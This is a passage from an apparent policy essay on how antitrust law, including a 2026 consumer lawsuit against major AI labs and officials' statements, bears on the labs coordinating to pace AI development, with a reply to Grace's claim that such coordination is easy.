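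A safety argument might not help even under the rule of reason. In a case that Felstead describes, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient towards AI because the possible harm is catastrophic. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. In the five-lab example, an expected legal cost of 2 per lab would cancel the labs' entire gain from an agreement.

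On September 18, four consumers filed such a suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

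American officials have mostly said that no exemption is necessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offering to meet with any frontier lab that has a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Officials can also point to a 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department that allowed companies to share information about cyber threats. But that statement concerned technical information and doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Lehane's view that OpenAI needs no waiver was likewise about safety discussions.

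The officials may therefore be right about sharing test results, while Amodei is right that a joint limit on progress is legally risky. Existing protections for joint research only partly cover such limits, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. AI companies seem to have wanted wider protection than Amodei's "narrow waiver", since they reportedly approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

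Official guidance would be a more modest remedy. The FTC and the Justice Department are revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow AI. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as Justice Department letters responding to specific plans. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance would reduce the uncertainty, but it would not bind the courts. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring labs to stop at specified thresholds, because complying with a law is not a conspiracy.

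### The case that coordination is easier than it looks

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questioned whether these obstacles are as large as people assume. In April she pointed out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk and are among the most powerful and capable people in the world. She asked whether, if they decided together that they wanted a pause, they would really be unable to win over the others they needed or work out how to verify it. She also asked those who see China as an insurmountable obstacle whether its leader is really beyond reason or incentives.

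Events later in the year partly support her. Within days of Amodei's September essay, the three other executives had endorsed pacing in some form, and by mid-November both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators in. The companies were evidently able to start cooperating. But they moved fastest on measures that required little sacrifice, and none of the joint steps taken by early December set a common limit on development or release. The antitrust lawsuit also shows why the four chief executives can't simply settle the matter privately among themselves.

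Grace's question assumes that the executives want to pause together, but Amodei rejects a complete stop and wants development to continue at a slower pace. He also writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Felstead attributes the failure of that year's open letter for a six-month pause to each lab's doubt that the others would follow, but for Amodei, at least, a guarantee that every other lab would stop might not have been enough.
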